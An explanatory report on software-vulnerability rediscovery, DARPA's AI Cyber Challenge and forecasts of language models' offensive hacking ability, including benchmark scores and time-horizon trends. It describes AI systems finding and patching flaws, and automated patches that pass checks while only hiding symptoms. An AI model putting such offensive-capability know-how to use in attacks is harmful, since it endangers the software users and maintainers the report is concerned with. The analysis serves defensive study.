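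Herr and colleagues published the first version of their paper in July 2017 and revised it that October. In the July version, they also suggested that up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year might be rediscoveries of flaws the US government was keeping secret. They got that figure by combining their rediscovery rates with an estimate of how many flaws the National Security Agency was using, a number outsiders can't check.

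Their more useful finding is that, for Chrome and Android, more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the original disclosure. A flaw that nobody else has found by then is much less likely to be rediscovered in any later month. Ozment suggested that people find the same flaws at about the same time because they use similar tools, and because when someone discovers a new kind of mistake or a promising new target, others look there too. Between August and October 2004, for example, people published 22 flaws in libraries that handle images.

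An average rate therefore combines flaws that several people find quickly with flaws that hardly anyone finds. Fixing the easily found flaws lets a defender stop attackers who search in the usual ways. The hard-to-find ones are safer to keep secret, so they are worth more to a spy agency.

### Geer's question and how to answer it

In a 2014 magazine article, Schneier asked whether vulnerabilities in software are sparse or dense. Dan Geer, a security specialist, took up the question in a speech at Black Hat that summer. *I am the reason we cannot have nice things on the Internet* (Geer, 2014), a mailing-list post, quotes the passage. Fixing one flaw is a real improvement if a program has six, but it "has no detectable value" if the program has 6,000.

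Geer thought flaws were scarce enough that the US government should offer ten times any competing bid for every vulnerability on the market and then publish them all. Sellers who refused would risk someone else finding the same flaw and selling it first, a risk Geer expected to grow as finders used more automation. Other countries' stockpiles would become worthless. The government never tried this, so his belief that flaws were scarce remains untested. Geer also noted that machines had begun to write very large web applications that contained flaws. He thought this might change his analysis but couldn't say in which direction.

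In 2015 Geer proposed estimating the number of flaws in a program with a method biologists use to count frogs in a pond. They catch some frogs, mark and release them, and see how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. For software, two teams would search the same program without sharing results. Suppose one finds 30 flaws and the other finds 40, with six in common. The second team has found 6 of the first team's 30, or 20%, so its 40 flaws are probably about 20% of the total, which would be 200. If the teams had 24 flaws in common, the estimate would be only 50.

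The method assumes that the teams search independently. If they use similar tools, they will find many of the same flaws, and the program will seem to have fewer than it does. After Schneier (2015) linked to the proposal in *How Many Vulnerabilities Are there in Software?*, readers raised further problems. One pointed out that new tools make hard flaws easy to find, so any estimate applies only to the tools of its time. Another observed that if attackers and defenders searched in exactly the same way, patching would help even in a program full of flaws. That reader found the weak point in Geer's question, because defenders need to know how many flaws an attacker could find, which may be far fewer than the program contains.

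### When both sides search harder

Rescorla and Geer asked what one more fix is worth. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, asked what happens when attackers and defenders both get much better at finding flaws, as they might with better tools. Their model makes three assumptions:

- What one side finds has no influence on what the other finds.
- Programmers add no new flaws during the search.
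- Twice the effort finds twice as many flaws, until none are left.

If each side finds x of the N flaws, the attacker can expect to hold this many that the defender has missed:

x × (N − x) / N

| Flaws each side finds | Attacker's zero-days, N = 20 | Attacker's zero-days, N = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 5 | 10 |
| 18 | 1.8 | 17.8 |
| 20 | 0 | 19.8 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 500 |
| 1,800 | 0 | 180 |
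| 2,000 | 0 | 0 |

While both sides find only a few flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so more searching mainly gives the attacker more zero-days, which agrees with Rescorla. Once each side has found half the flaws, more searching shrinks the attacker's supply of zero-days, eventually to nothing. Garfinkel and Dafoe saw the same rise and fall in some more realistic versions of the model. In one of these, further flaws get harder to find, as Böhme and Falk later found happens in fuzzing.

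However, their model counts the attacker's zero-days, and an attacker may need only one. If there are 20 flaws and each side has found 18, the attacker holds 1.8 zero-days on average, the same as when each side had found two. But the chance of holding at least one is over 99%. By this measure, the defender gains almost nothing until the last few flaws are gone. Defenders do much better if an attacker needs several flaws at once, as in a browser with multiple layers of defense, or if both sides tend to find the same flaws.

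Garfinkel and Dafoe thought automation might lead attackers and defenders to find more of the same flaws, which would help defenders, because highly optimized tools might search in more similar ways than people do. They therefore called the short-term effect of automation ambiguous. In the long run they expected it to favor defenders decisively, but only if tools could find a large majority of the flaws, and find them faster than programmers added new ones.

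Some evidence suggests that tools find similar flaws. In V8, the overlap between the flaws found by Google's fuzzer and those found by its language model was 25% or about 60%, depending on the method of comparison. Both figures are above the rates for human finders, although the two systems searched the same new code at the same time. Two attackers using the same language model would probably find more of the same flaws than these two systems did.

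The forecast can't be scored yet because it has no date, and nobody can tell when a program has passed the halfway point without knowing N. Still, Garfinkel and Dafoe deserve credit for stating what would have to be true. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) repeats their argument and notes that it depends on the number of vulnerabilities being finite "for any fixed system". However, few important systems stay fixed for long.

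### New code brings new flaws

Suppose programmers add ten flaws a year and defenders find a fixed share of all remaining flaws each year. The table shows how many are left after ten years if the software starts with 20 flaws or with 2,000.

| Share found each year | Starting with 20 | Starting with 2,000 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 38 | 250 | 40 |
| 50% | 10 | 12 | 10 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

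If the defender searches well enough, the starting number of flaws soon stops mattering. The defender never runs out of flaws to fix, but can keep the number low by finding new ones quickly. If the search is weak, a program that starts with 20 flaws ends up with more. This simple model assumes that the defender's tools can find every flaw. Any flaws they can't find will pile up, however quickly the defender finds the rest.

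Even in OpenBSD, 53 of the 140 flaws that Ozment and Schechter counted came from code added or changed after the first version. The next two releases had 33 and 22 reported flaws per million lines of new or changed code, compared with fewer than nine per million in the original. The difference may come partly from closer inspection, because one of those releases added encryption software, which attracts people looking for flaws. Later releases had lower rates, but people had also had less time to search them.

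Google fixed 45 vulnerabilities after Big Sleep reviewed new V8 code, which shows that V8's programmers were still adding flaws. These reviews give little evidence of how many old flaws are left.

Language models help programmers write more code, which may contain more flaws, but also help people check it. So Geer's uncertainty in 2014 about the effect of machine-written code is still reasonable.

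### Duplicates and yields in 2026

Anthropic's search of open-source software, part of Project Glasswing, has produced the largest public set of AI-found flaws in which to look for signs that flaws are running out. Anthropic lists the flaws in an online ledger, and VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares the ledger's totals over time.

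| | May | 8 September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Marked as duplicates | not given | 2 | 1,670 |

VulnCheck's post gives 1,654 duplicates in its text and 1,670 in its table, but both come to 4.4% of the findings. VulnCheck, which is very critical of the project, blames the duplicates on slow fixing, since the longer a flaw goes unfixed, the more likely someone else is to find and fix it first.

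That is plausible, but the 4.4% figure does not measure the rate of rediscovery. Anthropic had made only 7,349 of the findings public, and duplicates are hard to recognise among findings that few people have seen. If all the duplicates were among the public findings, they would make up 23% of them. The increase in recorded duplicates from two to over 1,600 in eight weeks also looks more like an update of the records than a sudden rise in rediscoveries, because Anthropic changes the ledger in large, infrequent batches. Some duplicates may even be two reports of the same flaw by Anthropic's own models.

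The overall yield has not fallen so far. Anthropic added about 3,100 findings between May and early September and about 11,800 in the next eight weeks. But the total can keep growing as long as Anthropic scans new projects, as OSS-Fuzz's did, even if the yield in every single project is falling. Anthropic also launched a scanning service for open-source maintainers in October, so it may have been searching more.

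Results for curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, are more informative. According to VulnCheck, curl's maintainers had received 34 published reports from the new service. They had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low in severity and had yet to assess nine. People had already searched curl thoroughly, so these results could mean that few flaws remain. They could equally mean that the scanner raises too many false alarms, and 34 reports are too few to tell which.

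The evidence is strong enough to reject both extreme views. Rediscovery is too common for Rescorla's most pessimistic case, in which the supply of flaws is effectively infinite and p is close to zero. But the old flaws that language models found in Firefox, FFmpeg and FreeBSD show that flaws can remain in a program after years of searching by one method. In code that changes little, the number of flaws a given method can find does seem to fall slowly. The total number, including flaws that only a future method will find, is still unknown.

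In a better test, researchers would run the same model several times on an unchanged copy of one program, with the same budget each time, and count the new confirmed flaws from each run. They would then repeat this with the next model. If the first model stopped finding new flaws and the next found hardly any, the program would probably have few left, at least few that models of that kind could find. If the next model found dozens, a defender who had stopped searching would need to start again as soon as attackers could use that model.

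## The AI Cyber Challenge, 2023 to 2025

In August 2023 DARPA announced a second contest for autonomous systems, the AI Cyber Challenge. This time, repairing a vulnerability was worth more than finding one. DARPA (2023) hoped for "a new generation of cybersecurity tools" that would use AI to protect critical infrastructure. It offered $29.5 million in prizes. Forty-two teams entered, and seven advanced from the semifinal in August 2024. The final began in June 2025.

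### Real projects, source code and points for patches

| | Cyber Grand Challenge final, 2016 | AI Cyber Challenge final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 82 programs written for the contest | 53 challenges based on real open-source projects |
| What the systems received | Compiled code | Source code in C or Java |
| Language models | None | Allowed, with $50,000 of credits per team |
| Proof of a flaw | A working exploit | An input that makes the program fail |
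| Rivals | Attacked each other | Worked separately |
| Running time | 9 hours | About 143 hours |

*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) studied the final using the organizers' data and all seven finalists' code. The organizers had planted 63 flaws in projects such as curl and Wireshark, a 4.9-million-line program that displays network traffic. They wrote most of the flaws by hand so that no language model could have seen them in training. Planted flaws can be easier to find than real ones, however. The projects came with build instructions and fuzz targets from OSS-Fuzz, so the systems did not have to work out how to run them.

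For 30 of the 63 flaws, the systems also knew roughly where to look, because the flaw was in a marked change to the code. They had six hours to examine such a change and 12 hours for a whole project. They could earn:

- 1 to 2 points for an input that triggered a flaw
- 3 to 6 points for a patch
- 0.5 to 1 point for judging whether a static analyzer's warning was correct
- up to 7 points for linking these results correctly, or a loss of up to 7 for linking them wrongly

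Every award except the linking points fell to half its value by the deadline. A system that only found a flaw could earn 2 points, while one that did everything perfectly could earn 16. A crash was enough to prove a flaw, so the results don't measure how well these systems could write exploits.

The organizers also multiplied each team's points on a challenge by 1 − (1 − r)^4, where r is the share of its submissions that were correct. A team lost almost no points if 90% of its submissions were correct, and only 6% if half were. Wrong patches were therefore much less of a problem in the contest than they would be for a maintainer, who has to review every one.

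### How ATLANTIS handled a project

Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, won the final with a system called ATLANTIS. Kim, Han and colleagues (2025), in *ATLANTIS*, describe how it worked:

1. A central server receives a project and starts a separate manager for it on its own machines, so that a failure there doesn't stop work on other projects.
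2. The manager compiles the project in several versions, lists its fuzz targets and divides the available money among the parts of the system.
3. Several bug finders start at once. Some use coverage-guided fuzzing or symbolic execution. Language models write small programs that generate inputs in the right format, and other models read the code and try to build a triggering input directly.
4. When a bug finder reports a crash, the manager repeats it in a copy of the organizers' environment. If the challenge concerns a change, the manager also checks that the older version doesn't crash. It then compares the functions that were running at the time with those in earlier crashes, to avoid reporting the same flaw twice.
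5. The manager submits the input and passes it to a group of patching agents. ATLANTIS accepts the first patch that compiles, stops the crash and passes the project's tests.
6. The manager links the patch to the input and to any matching warning, and submits them together.

Patching agents often failed because they lacked the relevant code. *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (Team Atlanta, 2026) describes a flaw in the nginx web server from the semifinal. Only five of an agent's 20 patches compiled, because two definitions it needed were elsewhere in the project. When the team supplied those definitions, 18 of 20 compiled. For the final, the team trained a small model to find this kind of missing information.

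The team also built overlapping but largely independent bug finders, so that one could fail without stopping the rest. The most conservative one, which worked on both languages and did not change the projects' build process, produced 84 of the 118 triggering inputs that passed verification in the surviving logs.

Even so, one line of code could have stopped ATLANTIS from patching some projects at all. The line blocked patches to any file with "fuzz" in its path, because such files normally belong to the tests. Hours before the deadline, Team Atlanta discovered that the organizers had put "ossfuzz" in project names. The team fixed the line, and learned afterwards that no project in the final had such a name.

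### Theori's bet on language models

The security company Theori, which came third, relied on language models from the start and kept fuzzing mainly as a backup. Theori (2025) gives several reasons, including that its system, RoboDuck, would improve "for free" as the models did. The team knew the older methods well, and some members had worked on Mayhem, the winner in 2016.

RoboDuck first collects possible bugs. The static analyzer Infer reports operations it can't prove safe, and with Theori's settings about 99.9% of its reports were false alarms. Language models also look for bugs in the code, either one function at a time or in large pieces. A model then classifies each possible bug as "likely" or "unlikely" to be real, and RoboDuck computes a score from the probabilities of those two answers. This costs about a tenth of a cent per bug. Only the top 20% go to an agent that can look through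 the code, at about 50 cents each. For 10,000 possible bugs, the two steps cost about $1,010, compared with $5,000 for sending them all to the agent, but real bugs with low scores never reach the agent.

Another agent tries to trigger each remaining flaw. It uses a short program that converts meaningful values, such as a user name and password, into the format the software expects. It can ask one helper agent about the code and have another run a debugger. Three models work on the same flaw in parallel, and when one succeeds, the others stop. Meanwhile, a patching agent writes a repair.

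Theori gave RoboDuck's agents narrow tools. Its *Building Effective LLM Agents* (2025) explains that an agent with free use of the command line might search all of Linux for the word "main" and get nine megabytes of text, far more than it could read. RoboDuck's tools instead returned a single definition or a short list of places where the code used it.

RoboDuck also submitted patches for flaws it had not triggered. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025), a finalist's comparison of the teams, says Theori allowed up to two of these for every patch backed by a triggering input. Three of the patches without one were correct, according to Team Atlanta, which had disabled this feature in its own system. But only 44% of all Theori's submissions were correct, and the accuracy penalty took 16.3 points from its score. Theori finished 8.7 points behind Trail of Bits. Without the accuracy penalties, it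 would have come second and won $3 million instead of $1.5 million.

### Fifty-four flaws out of 63 or 70

| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 59 | 63 |
| Found by at least one system | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Patched by at least one system | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Patched, as a share of those found | 68% | 80% |
| Average time to patch | 2 hours | 45 minutes |
| Real flaws found | 1 | 18 |

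DARPA has published two different percentages for the 54 planted flaws that the systems found. At the award ceremony, Andrew Carney, who managed the contest, said 70 flaws had been planted, so his slides, *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, show 77% found and 61% patched. The contest's administrator later reviewed the total and reduced it to 63, which raised the figures to 86% and 68%. An editor's note in DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) explains the correction, but a DARPA podcast released in September 2025 still used 70.

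The corrected announcement contains another mistake. It gives 68% as the share of identified flaws that the systems patched, but the 43 patched flaws were 68% of all those planted and 80% of those identified. In the semifinal, the systems had already patched 68% of the flaws they identified, so they improved much more at finding flaws than at patching the ones they found.

*New competition spawns a lifeline for critical infrastructure security* (Sabin, 2025) presented the jump from 37% as a sign of how quickly AI was advancing. Better models probably helped, but the two rounds used different flaws and mostly different projects. Finalists also did more to manage their own computers and budgets, and they practised in three unscored rounds. In the semifinal, but not the final, a system needed its own input that triggered a flaw before it could get credit for patching it.

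The totals also combine seven systems, and no single system did as well.

| Team | Score | Flaws found | Correct submissions | Money spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 43 | 91% | $103,300 |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 28 | 89% | $39,600 |
| Theori | 210.7 | 34 | 44% | $31,800 |
| All You Need Is a Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 28 | 54% | $75,400 |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 28 | 95% | $57,800 |
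| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 41 | 89% | $39,800 |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1 | 43% | $7,800 |

Kim and colleagues treat the numbers of flaws found as shares of the 70 planted flaws. But Sheng, Woodcock and colleagues (2025) report in *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* that six of the 28 flaws their team found were real ones that nobody had planted. The other teams' totals probably include real flaws too, so even Team Atlanta found at most 68% of the 63 planted flaws.

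### What $152 paid for

DARPA also announced an average cost of about $152 per task. Carney's slides define this as the cost of one success, which could be an input that triggers a flaw, a patch, a verdict on a warning or a set of linked results, so it is not the cost of finding and fixing a flaw.

The $152 figure is also hard to reconcile with the $359,000 that the teams spent in the final, which would have paid for about 2,360 successes at that rate. Zhang and colleagues count only 590 submissions, right or wrong, after removing duplicates. DARPA's calculation therefore probably included duplicates or left out some of the spending.

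The cost per successful patch is a more useful figure. Trail of Bits (2025) reports 19 successful patches from its system, Buttercup, which spent $39,600, or about $2,100 per patch, including the search for the flaw. That may still be a good price for fixing a serious vulnerability, but it leaves out the cost of building Buttercup, for which Trail of Bits had $2 million in semifinal prize money, and the work of the people who checked the patches afterwards.

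The 45-minute average also covers only the time the systems took to submit patches, not the time a maintainer would need to review and release them.

### Disk space, memory and wrong patches

Team Atlanta scored nearly 80% more than the runner-up, and Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to stability. Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive early on, but their systems almost stopped scoring about halfway through. The likely cause was Wireshark, whose compiled fuzz targets filled about a terabyte of disk space. Lacrosse's main scheduling machine ran out of memory, and its system submitted over 1,200 inputs for a single flaw. 42-b3yond-6ug found almost as many flaws as the winner but lost most of its patch points because of a bug in its submission code.

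Members of Team Atlanta led this study, so the winners were partly explaining their own victory. However, their co-authors included organizers and members of two other teams, and the study reports that ATLANTIS failed silently on every challenge from one Java project.

The researchers then tested simpler tools on the planted flaws. Ordinary fuzzing found 34 of the 63. It found 30 of the 40 in C but only four of the 23 in Java, where inputs often have to follow stricter rules. Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose programming agent, correctly patched 33 of the 63 when the researchers gave it triggering inputs. They concluded that a system that reliably applied these basic tools could have finished in the top three. This may overstate what the tools could do, because the researchers ran the fuzzers only on targets they knew contained a flaw.

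Language models did extend what the systems could find. The finalists found 22 planted flaws that ordinary fuzzing had missed, 15 of them in marked changes. Triggering some of these flaws required a valid spreadsheet or specially encoded text, which a fuzzer that alters inputs at random would rarely produce. But a model could also make mistakes in a long calculation, and every system missed two flaws in curl that required several steps of encryption or similar transformations.

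Many patches passed every automatic check but were wrong. Claude Code produced passing patches for 53 flaws, and experts rejected 20 of them. Some hid the symptom, for example by stopping an endless loop after a fixed number of rounds without fixing the cause. Others changed the program's normal behavior, and one gave an image the wrong colors along its edges. Some contest systems were more accurate, but 16% of Team Atlanta's patches and 21% of Trail of Bits' were still wrong.

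The Claude Code part of this experiment cost about $120 in model fees, but one person needed a week to check its patches. Patches that are cheap to generate can therefore still take maintainers a lot of work to review.

### From skepticism to three kinds of trust

DARPA was not certain that language models would help. HSToday reported that at the launch, Perri Adams, the contest's first manager, saw significant potential in AI if people used it responsibly. After the semifinal, Carney said in a DARPA announcement (2024) that "we didn't know if our hypothesis would be proven".

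Some contestants had stronger doubts. In DARPA's September 2025 podcast *AIxCC*, Kathleen Fisher, who directed the DARPA office behind the contest, recalled that these teams had expected traditional program analysis to win. DARPA had an interest in telling this story afterwards, but Team Atlanta's leader, Taesoo Kim, confirmed it for at least his own team. He told the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) that the team had been "extremely skeptical" about AI tools at the start.

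By the final, Team Atlanta was spending more on language models than any other team, and it trusted them more in some parts of ATLANTIS than in others. In some parts, the models supplied inputs to ordinary fuzzers. In others, they guessed the format of an input, and a wrong guess wasted time but did no other harm. The parts that gave a model the most freedom let it search the code and build an input to trigger a bug on its own. The team still thought traditional analysis was essential, though it had to rework existing tools to handle projects as large as those in the competition.

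Theori had relied on models from the beginning, but it too was "pleasantly surprised" by how well its agents worked. All You Need Is a Fuzzing Brain, which came fourth, relied on them even more and got about 90% of its bug-triggering inputs directly from models, according to Trail of Bits.

Teams that spent more on models generally scored higher. But this is weak evidence that the models determined the results, because a system that crashed stopped both spending and scoring.

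### The new floor

On the day of the awards, Carney told reporters, "This is the new floor. It will rapidly improve." This forecast was right. In February 2026, Team Atlanta gave ten combinations of off-the-shelf agents and models the inputs that triggered the final's 63 flaws. The best combination correctly patched about 45, slightly more than all seven finalists together.

The agents had an easier task than the finalists, which had to find each flaw before patching it. A better comparison is with the earlier test, in which Claude Code, using a model from February 2025, produced 33 correct patches. The improvement may be larger than it looks, because Claude Code had three runs at each flaw and the newer agents had one. The choice of model affected the results more than the choice of agent software.

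*A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (Xu, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) compared Claude Code with three designs based on the finalists' patching systems. Claude Code repaired 16 of 19 Java flaws, and the best of the other designs repaired 13. Claude Code also used many more tokens. The researchers counted a patch as correct if it passed the automatic tests, so some of these repairs may have been wrong too.

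Specialized design can still help. *Prism* (2026) describes a patching system that fixed 77 of 92 flaws from the contest (84%), at least 27 percentage points more than any other system in its comparison. ATLANTIS had a patching agent of the same name. But the general-purpose agents had needed only about six months to match the finalists at patching. By April 2026, Anthropic's researchers were also finding old flaws in FreeBSD and FFmpeg with a much simpler set-up than ATLANTIS.

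Carney deserves only modest credit for the forecast, because it had no threshold for success and the teams' tools were unlikely to get worse. Theori was also right that better models would improve its system without extra work, but those models also helped people who had never built such a system find vulnerabilities.

### Twenty-seven confirmed flaws and a slow start

More broadly, DARPA's director, Stephen Winchell, forecast that the technology "will give defenders a much-needed edge" in finding and patching flaws. Michael Brown of Trail of Bits said AI had long promised to shift the advantage back to defenders, and that the promise had now been "finally delivered on".

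It is encouraging that the systems found real flaws. DARPA first counted 18, with patches for 11 of those, all in Java. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 in ten projects, with patches for 12. According to OpenSSF, the security company Ada Logics reproduced and confirmed 27 issues before anyone reported them to the maintainers. It worked with OSTIF, a nonprofit that arranges security reviews of open-source software. The totals may differ because people disagreed about which reports described the same flaw.

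Twenty-seven bugs is not many compared with the nearly 700 a month that OSS-Fuzz was helping to fix, but the contest lasted six days and most of the projects had already been through OSS-Fuzz. Checking the bugs took several rounds of tests and continued meetings with the teams, which few maintainers could organize for every batch of reports.

All seven teams published their code, as the rules required. ATLANTIS needed a large cloud installation, so Team Atlanta began work on a version for a single workstation. The team also gave $2 million, half its prize, to a Georgia Tech laboratory, partly to continue the search for flaws in open-source projects. Trail of Bits released a version of Buttercup for laptops. Theori announced a commercial product, Xint Code, in December 2025.

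In 2026, after the code had been published, Zhang and colleagues still listed several obstacles to adopting the systems. The finalists had designed them for budgets of hundreds of dollars per challenge, while small projects need something cheap that runs on one machine. Maintainers would also have to fit the systems into the way they already test and release software. Cybersecurity Dive reported that operators of critical infrastructure often use customized equipment on which they struggle to test patches, if they can install them at all.

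Wrong patches also remain an obstacle. In Team Atlanta's 2026 test, about 20% of the best agent's patches passed every check but were wrong, so maintainers would have to find the errors themselves. The team found that a model could often pick a better patch when it saw candidates from three different agents, but its choices still needed review.

Brown's claim that the promise had been delivered was therefore premature. The systems could produce many patches quickly and cheaply, but defenders gain only when correct patches reach users. Winchell's forecast is too vague to test because it had no date or measure of an "edge".

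To encourage adoption, DARPA and its health-research counterpart, ARPA-H, set aside $1.4 million, or up to $200,000 for each finalist, to get the systems into software that critical infrastructure uses. They pay the teams $10,000 at a time as they make progress, so a team would have to qualify 20 times to collect the full amount.

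## Forecasts of language models' hacking ability, 2023 to 2026

Unlike Carney, some forecasters gave numbers and dates for how well language models would hack, and many of those dates have passed. Before these forecasts, most evidence about the models' hacking ability came from tests on which they did badly.

### The low estimates of 2023 and 2024

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it reported that the model was less effective than existing tools at finding new vulnerabilities. Anyone who plans around such an assessment of one model at one time is using it as a forecast. This forecast held for at most 20 months, because in November 2024 Google announced that Big Sleep had found a memory error in SQLite.

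Some low scores were due more to poor tools than to poor models. In April 2024 Meta published CyberSecEval 2, which asked models to write inputs that would break short programs. The best score on buffer overflows was 5%. Two months later, Google's Project Zero let models of the same generation browse the code, use a debugger and make several attempts, and the best score rose to 100%. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar gap in programming. One model solved about 33% of a set of coding tasks with the paper's simple tools and 62% with the best public ones.

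Evaluators also kept runs short to save money. According to the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), many earlier models lost track of long tasks and could not recover from mistakes, so longer runs rarely raised their scores. Newer models do better with longer runs, so evaluators who keep the same limits now miss some of their ability.

Contest puzzles also misled people because a model that fails most of them can still find flaws in real software, as Big Sleep did. A puzzle usually has one intended flaw, and a model that misses it scores nothing. Someone searching real software can run the model on a hundred projects and keep whatever it finds.

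Low estimates of models' hacking ability soon became outdated, as OpenAI's own risk ratings show. At the end of 2024, OpenAI rated its models' hacking ability "low", the lowest of four levels. One of its systems reached "medium" by April 2025. Irregular's *Offense at Scale* reports that OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex "high" as a precaution in early 2026. A model reaches that level if it can write working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems or give meaningful help with complex, stealthy break-ins.

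Even some results from 2025 are out of date. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes an experiment in which people had eight hours to solve hacking puzzles with the best chatbots of August 2025. Even participants with some security background found the harder puzzles very difficult. People with no security background can now solve all of them with an agent such as Claude Code. Both the models and the tools had changed, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

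### Three forecasts for one benchmark

The most common benchmark was Cybench, a set of 40 puzzles from four professional-level capture-the-flag contests. The fastest human team needed two minutes for the easiest puzzle and nearly 25 hours for the hardest.

*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey that asked people to predict the best Cybench score by the end of 2025. It ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and 421 people took part, mostly followers of the AI Digest website. Pimpale and colleagues made their forecast in February 2025 by extending past trends. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress. Its hacking milestones appear in a supplement, Dean's *Security Forecast* (2025).

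| Forecaster | Best guess | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Binksmith and colleagues' survey | 62% by the end of 2025 | 82% |
| Pimpale and colleagues | 66% in January 2026 | At least 82% |
| Dean | 80% in December 2025 | 82% |
| Dean | 100% in December 2026 | 100% on 35 of the 40 puzzles by April 2026 |

The survey's median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined the explanations of a few dozen respondents. Some called the puzzles hard without working out what the existing trend implied. Many thought AI companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores because these would attract scrutiny.

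The organizers had also told respondents that the best score so far was 35%, not knowing that the US government's AI testers had already measured 45%. The median respondent expected a gain of 27 points. Starting from 45%, the same gain would have produced a forecast of 72% and halved the error.

The median respondent to the same survey gave a 60% chance that OpenAI's hacking rating would rise to "medium" in 2025, and it did.

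### A range that began two months too late

Pimpale and colleagues gave a range as well as a best guess, so their forecast can be checked more strictly. They worked in three steps:

1. They plotted the best models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers, and found that the ratings rose in a nearly straight line over time.
2. They fitted an S-shaped curve linking a model's rating to its Cybench score. Such a curve is steep in the middle and flattens near 0% and 100%.
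3. They extended the straight line to a future date and used the curve to turn the expected rating into a score.

The method had a typical error of about 10 points when tested on older results from general benchmarks. For January 2026, Pimpale and colleagues forecast a score of 55% for models with simple tools and 66% for models with the best tools. They expected models with the best tools to reach 90% in December 2026, with a 95% range from April 2026 to April 2029.

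The models reached the forecast level earlier than predicted. *Section 3*, a summary of Anthropic's test results, reports first-attempt scores of 89% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 100% for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 dates from February 2026, ten months before the forecast's best guess and two months before its range began.

This date is doubtful for two reasons. First, Anthropic used only 35 of the 40 puzzles. A model that solved all 35 but would have failed the other five would score 87.5% on the full set, while solving one of the five would bring it to 90%. Second, AI World reports that Opus 4.6 needed up to 30 attempts per puzzle to reach about 100%. If so, Claude Mythos Preview, the model behind the FreeBSD exploit, was the first to get a perfect score on first attempts, in April 2026. That result would still be at the very edge of the range.

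The miss could be due to chance, since even a good 95% range misses one time in 20. But Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecast might be too cautious, because it did not account for companies' recent move to train models to reason at length before answering. The method relied mostly on earlier models. They were right that the forecast might be too cautious, but their range did not allow enough for that error.

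### The hacking milestones in *AI 2027*

Dean's 80% was close to the actual 82%, but Dean was forecasting the score of the best model inside any company, with up to ten attempts at each puzzle and costing no more than human labor. A model that scores 82% in public tests would probably do better under those rules, so Dean may have been a little too cautious. Dean's forecast of 100% for December 2026 was right, but at least one model scored 100% on Anthropic's 35 puzzles about eight months early.

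This is surprising because *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred on most other measures. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. It judged that models were already very strong at helping people hack, but said it was "unclear how good AIs are on their own".

Dean also forecast a "hacking horizon", the length of task at which an AI succeeds half the time, measured by how long a top team of five would take. The forecast was 50 minutes for December 2025, five hours for December 2026 and 24 hours for April 2027.

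Dean derived the five-hour figure from Cybench, a benchmark of puzzles from hacking contests. A model that solved every puzzle would have solved one that took a human team 25 hours. Contest organizers make sure that each puzzle has a solution, but a hacker facing a real system may try about five approaches before one works, so Dean divided the 25 hours by five.

Nobody has measured this horizon as Dean defined it, so the milestones for 2025 and 2026 can't be scored exactly. The later milestones are still open, and they depend heavily on the rest of the scenario, in which AI speeds up its own development. In that scenario, the horizon grows from 24 hours in April 2027 to 200,000 hours that December, doubling about every 19 days.

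### How to extend a trend in task length

Researchers have measured something close to Dean's horizon by adapting a method that METR developed for programming. Peters (2025), in *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, applied it to 552 hacking and command-line tasks. Some took an expert about a second and others many hours. The method has four steps:

1. Estimate how long each task takes a human expert.
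2. Have each model try every task.
3. Fit a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and find the length at which it is 50%. This is the model's time horizon.
4. Plot the horizons of the best models against their release dates and calculate how long the horizon takes to double.

If the horizon is now h and doubles every d months, then after t months it will be

h × 2^(t/d)

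Peters found a horizon of six minutes in mid-2025 and a doubling time of about five months. Peters wrote that, at that rate, models could handle week-long tasks in a little over five years. Those figures give about four and a half years for a full 168-hour week, and three and a half for a 40-hour working week.

A small difference in doubling time makes a large difference to the horizon over several years. In three years, a horizon that doubles every eight months grows 23-fold, while one that doubles every 4.7 months grows about 200-fold. AISI published both rates within a few months of each other, as its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains.

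| Estimate | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Peters, mid-2025 | About 5 months |
| AISI, November 2025 | 8 months |
| AISI, February 2026, for models since late 2024 | 4.7 months |
| Lyptus Research, 2026, for models since 2019 | 9.8 months |
| Lyptus Research, 2026, for models since 2024 | 5.7 months |

The figures for Lyptus, an AI safety research firm, come from The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Ten security professionals helped Lyptus set the human times. Lyptus also added 291 new tasks to existing benchmarks, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 452*.

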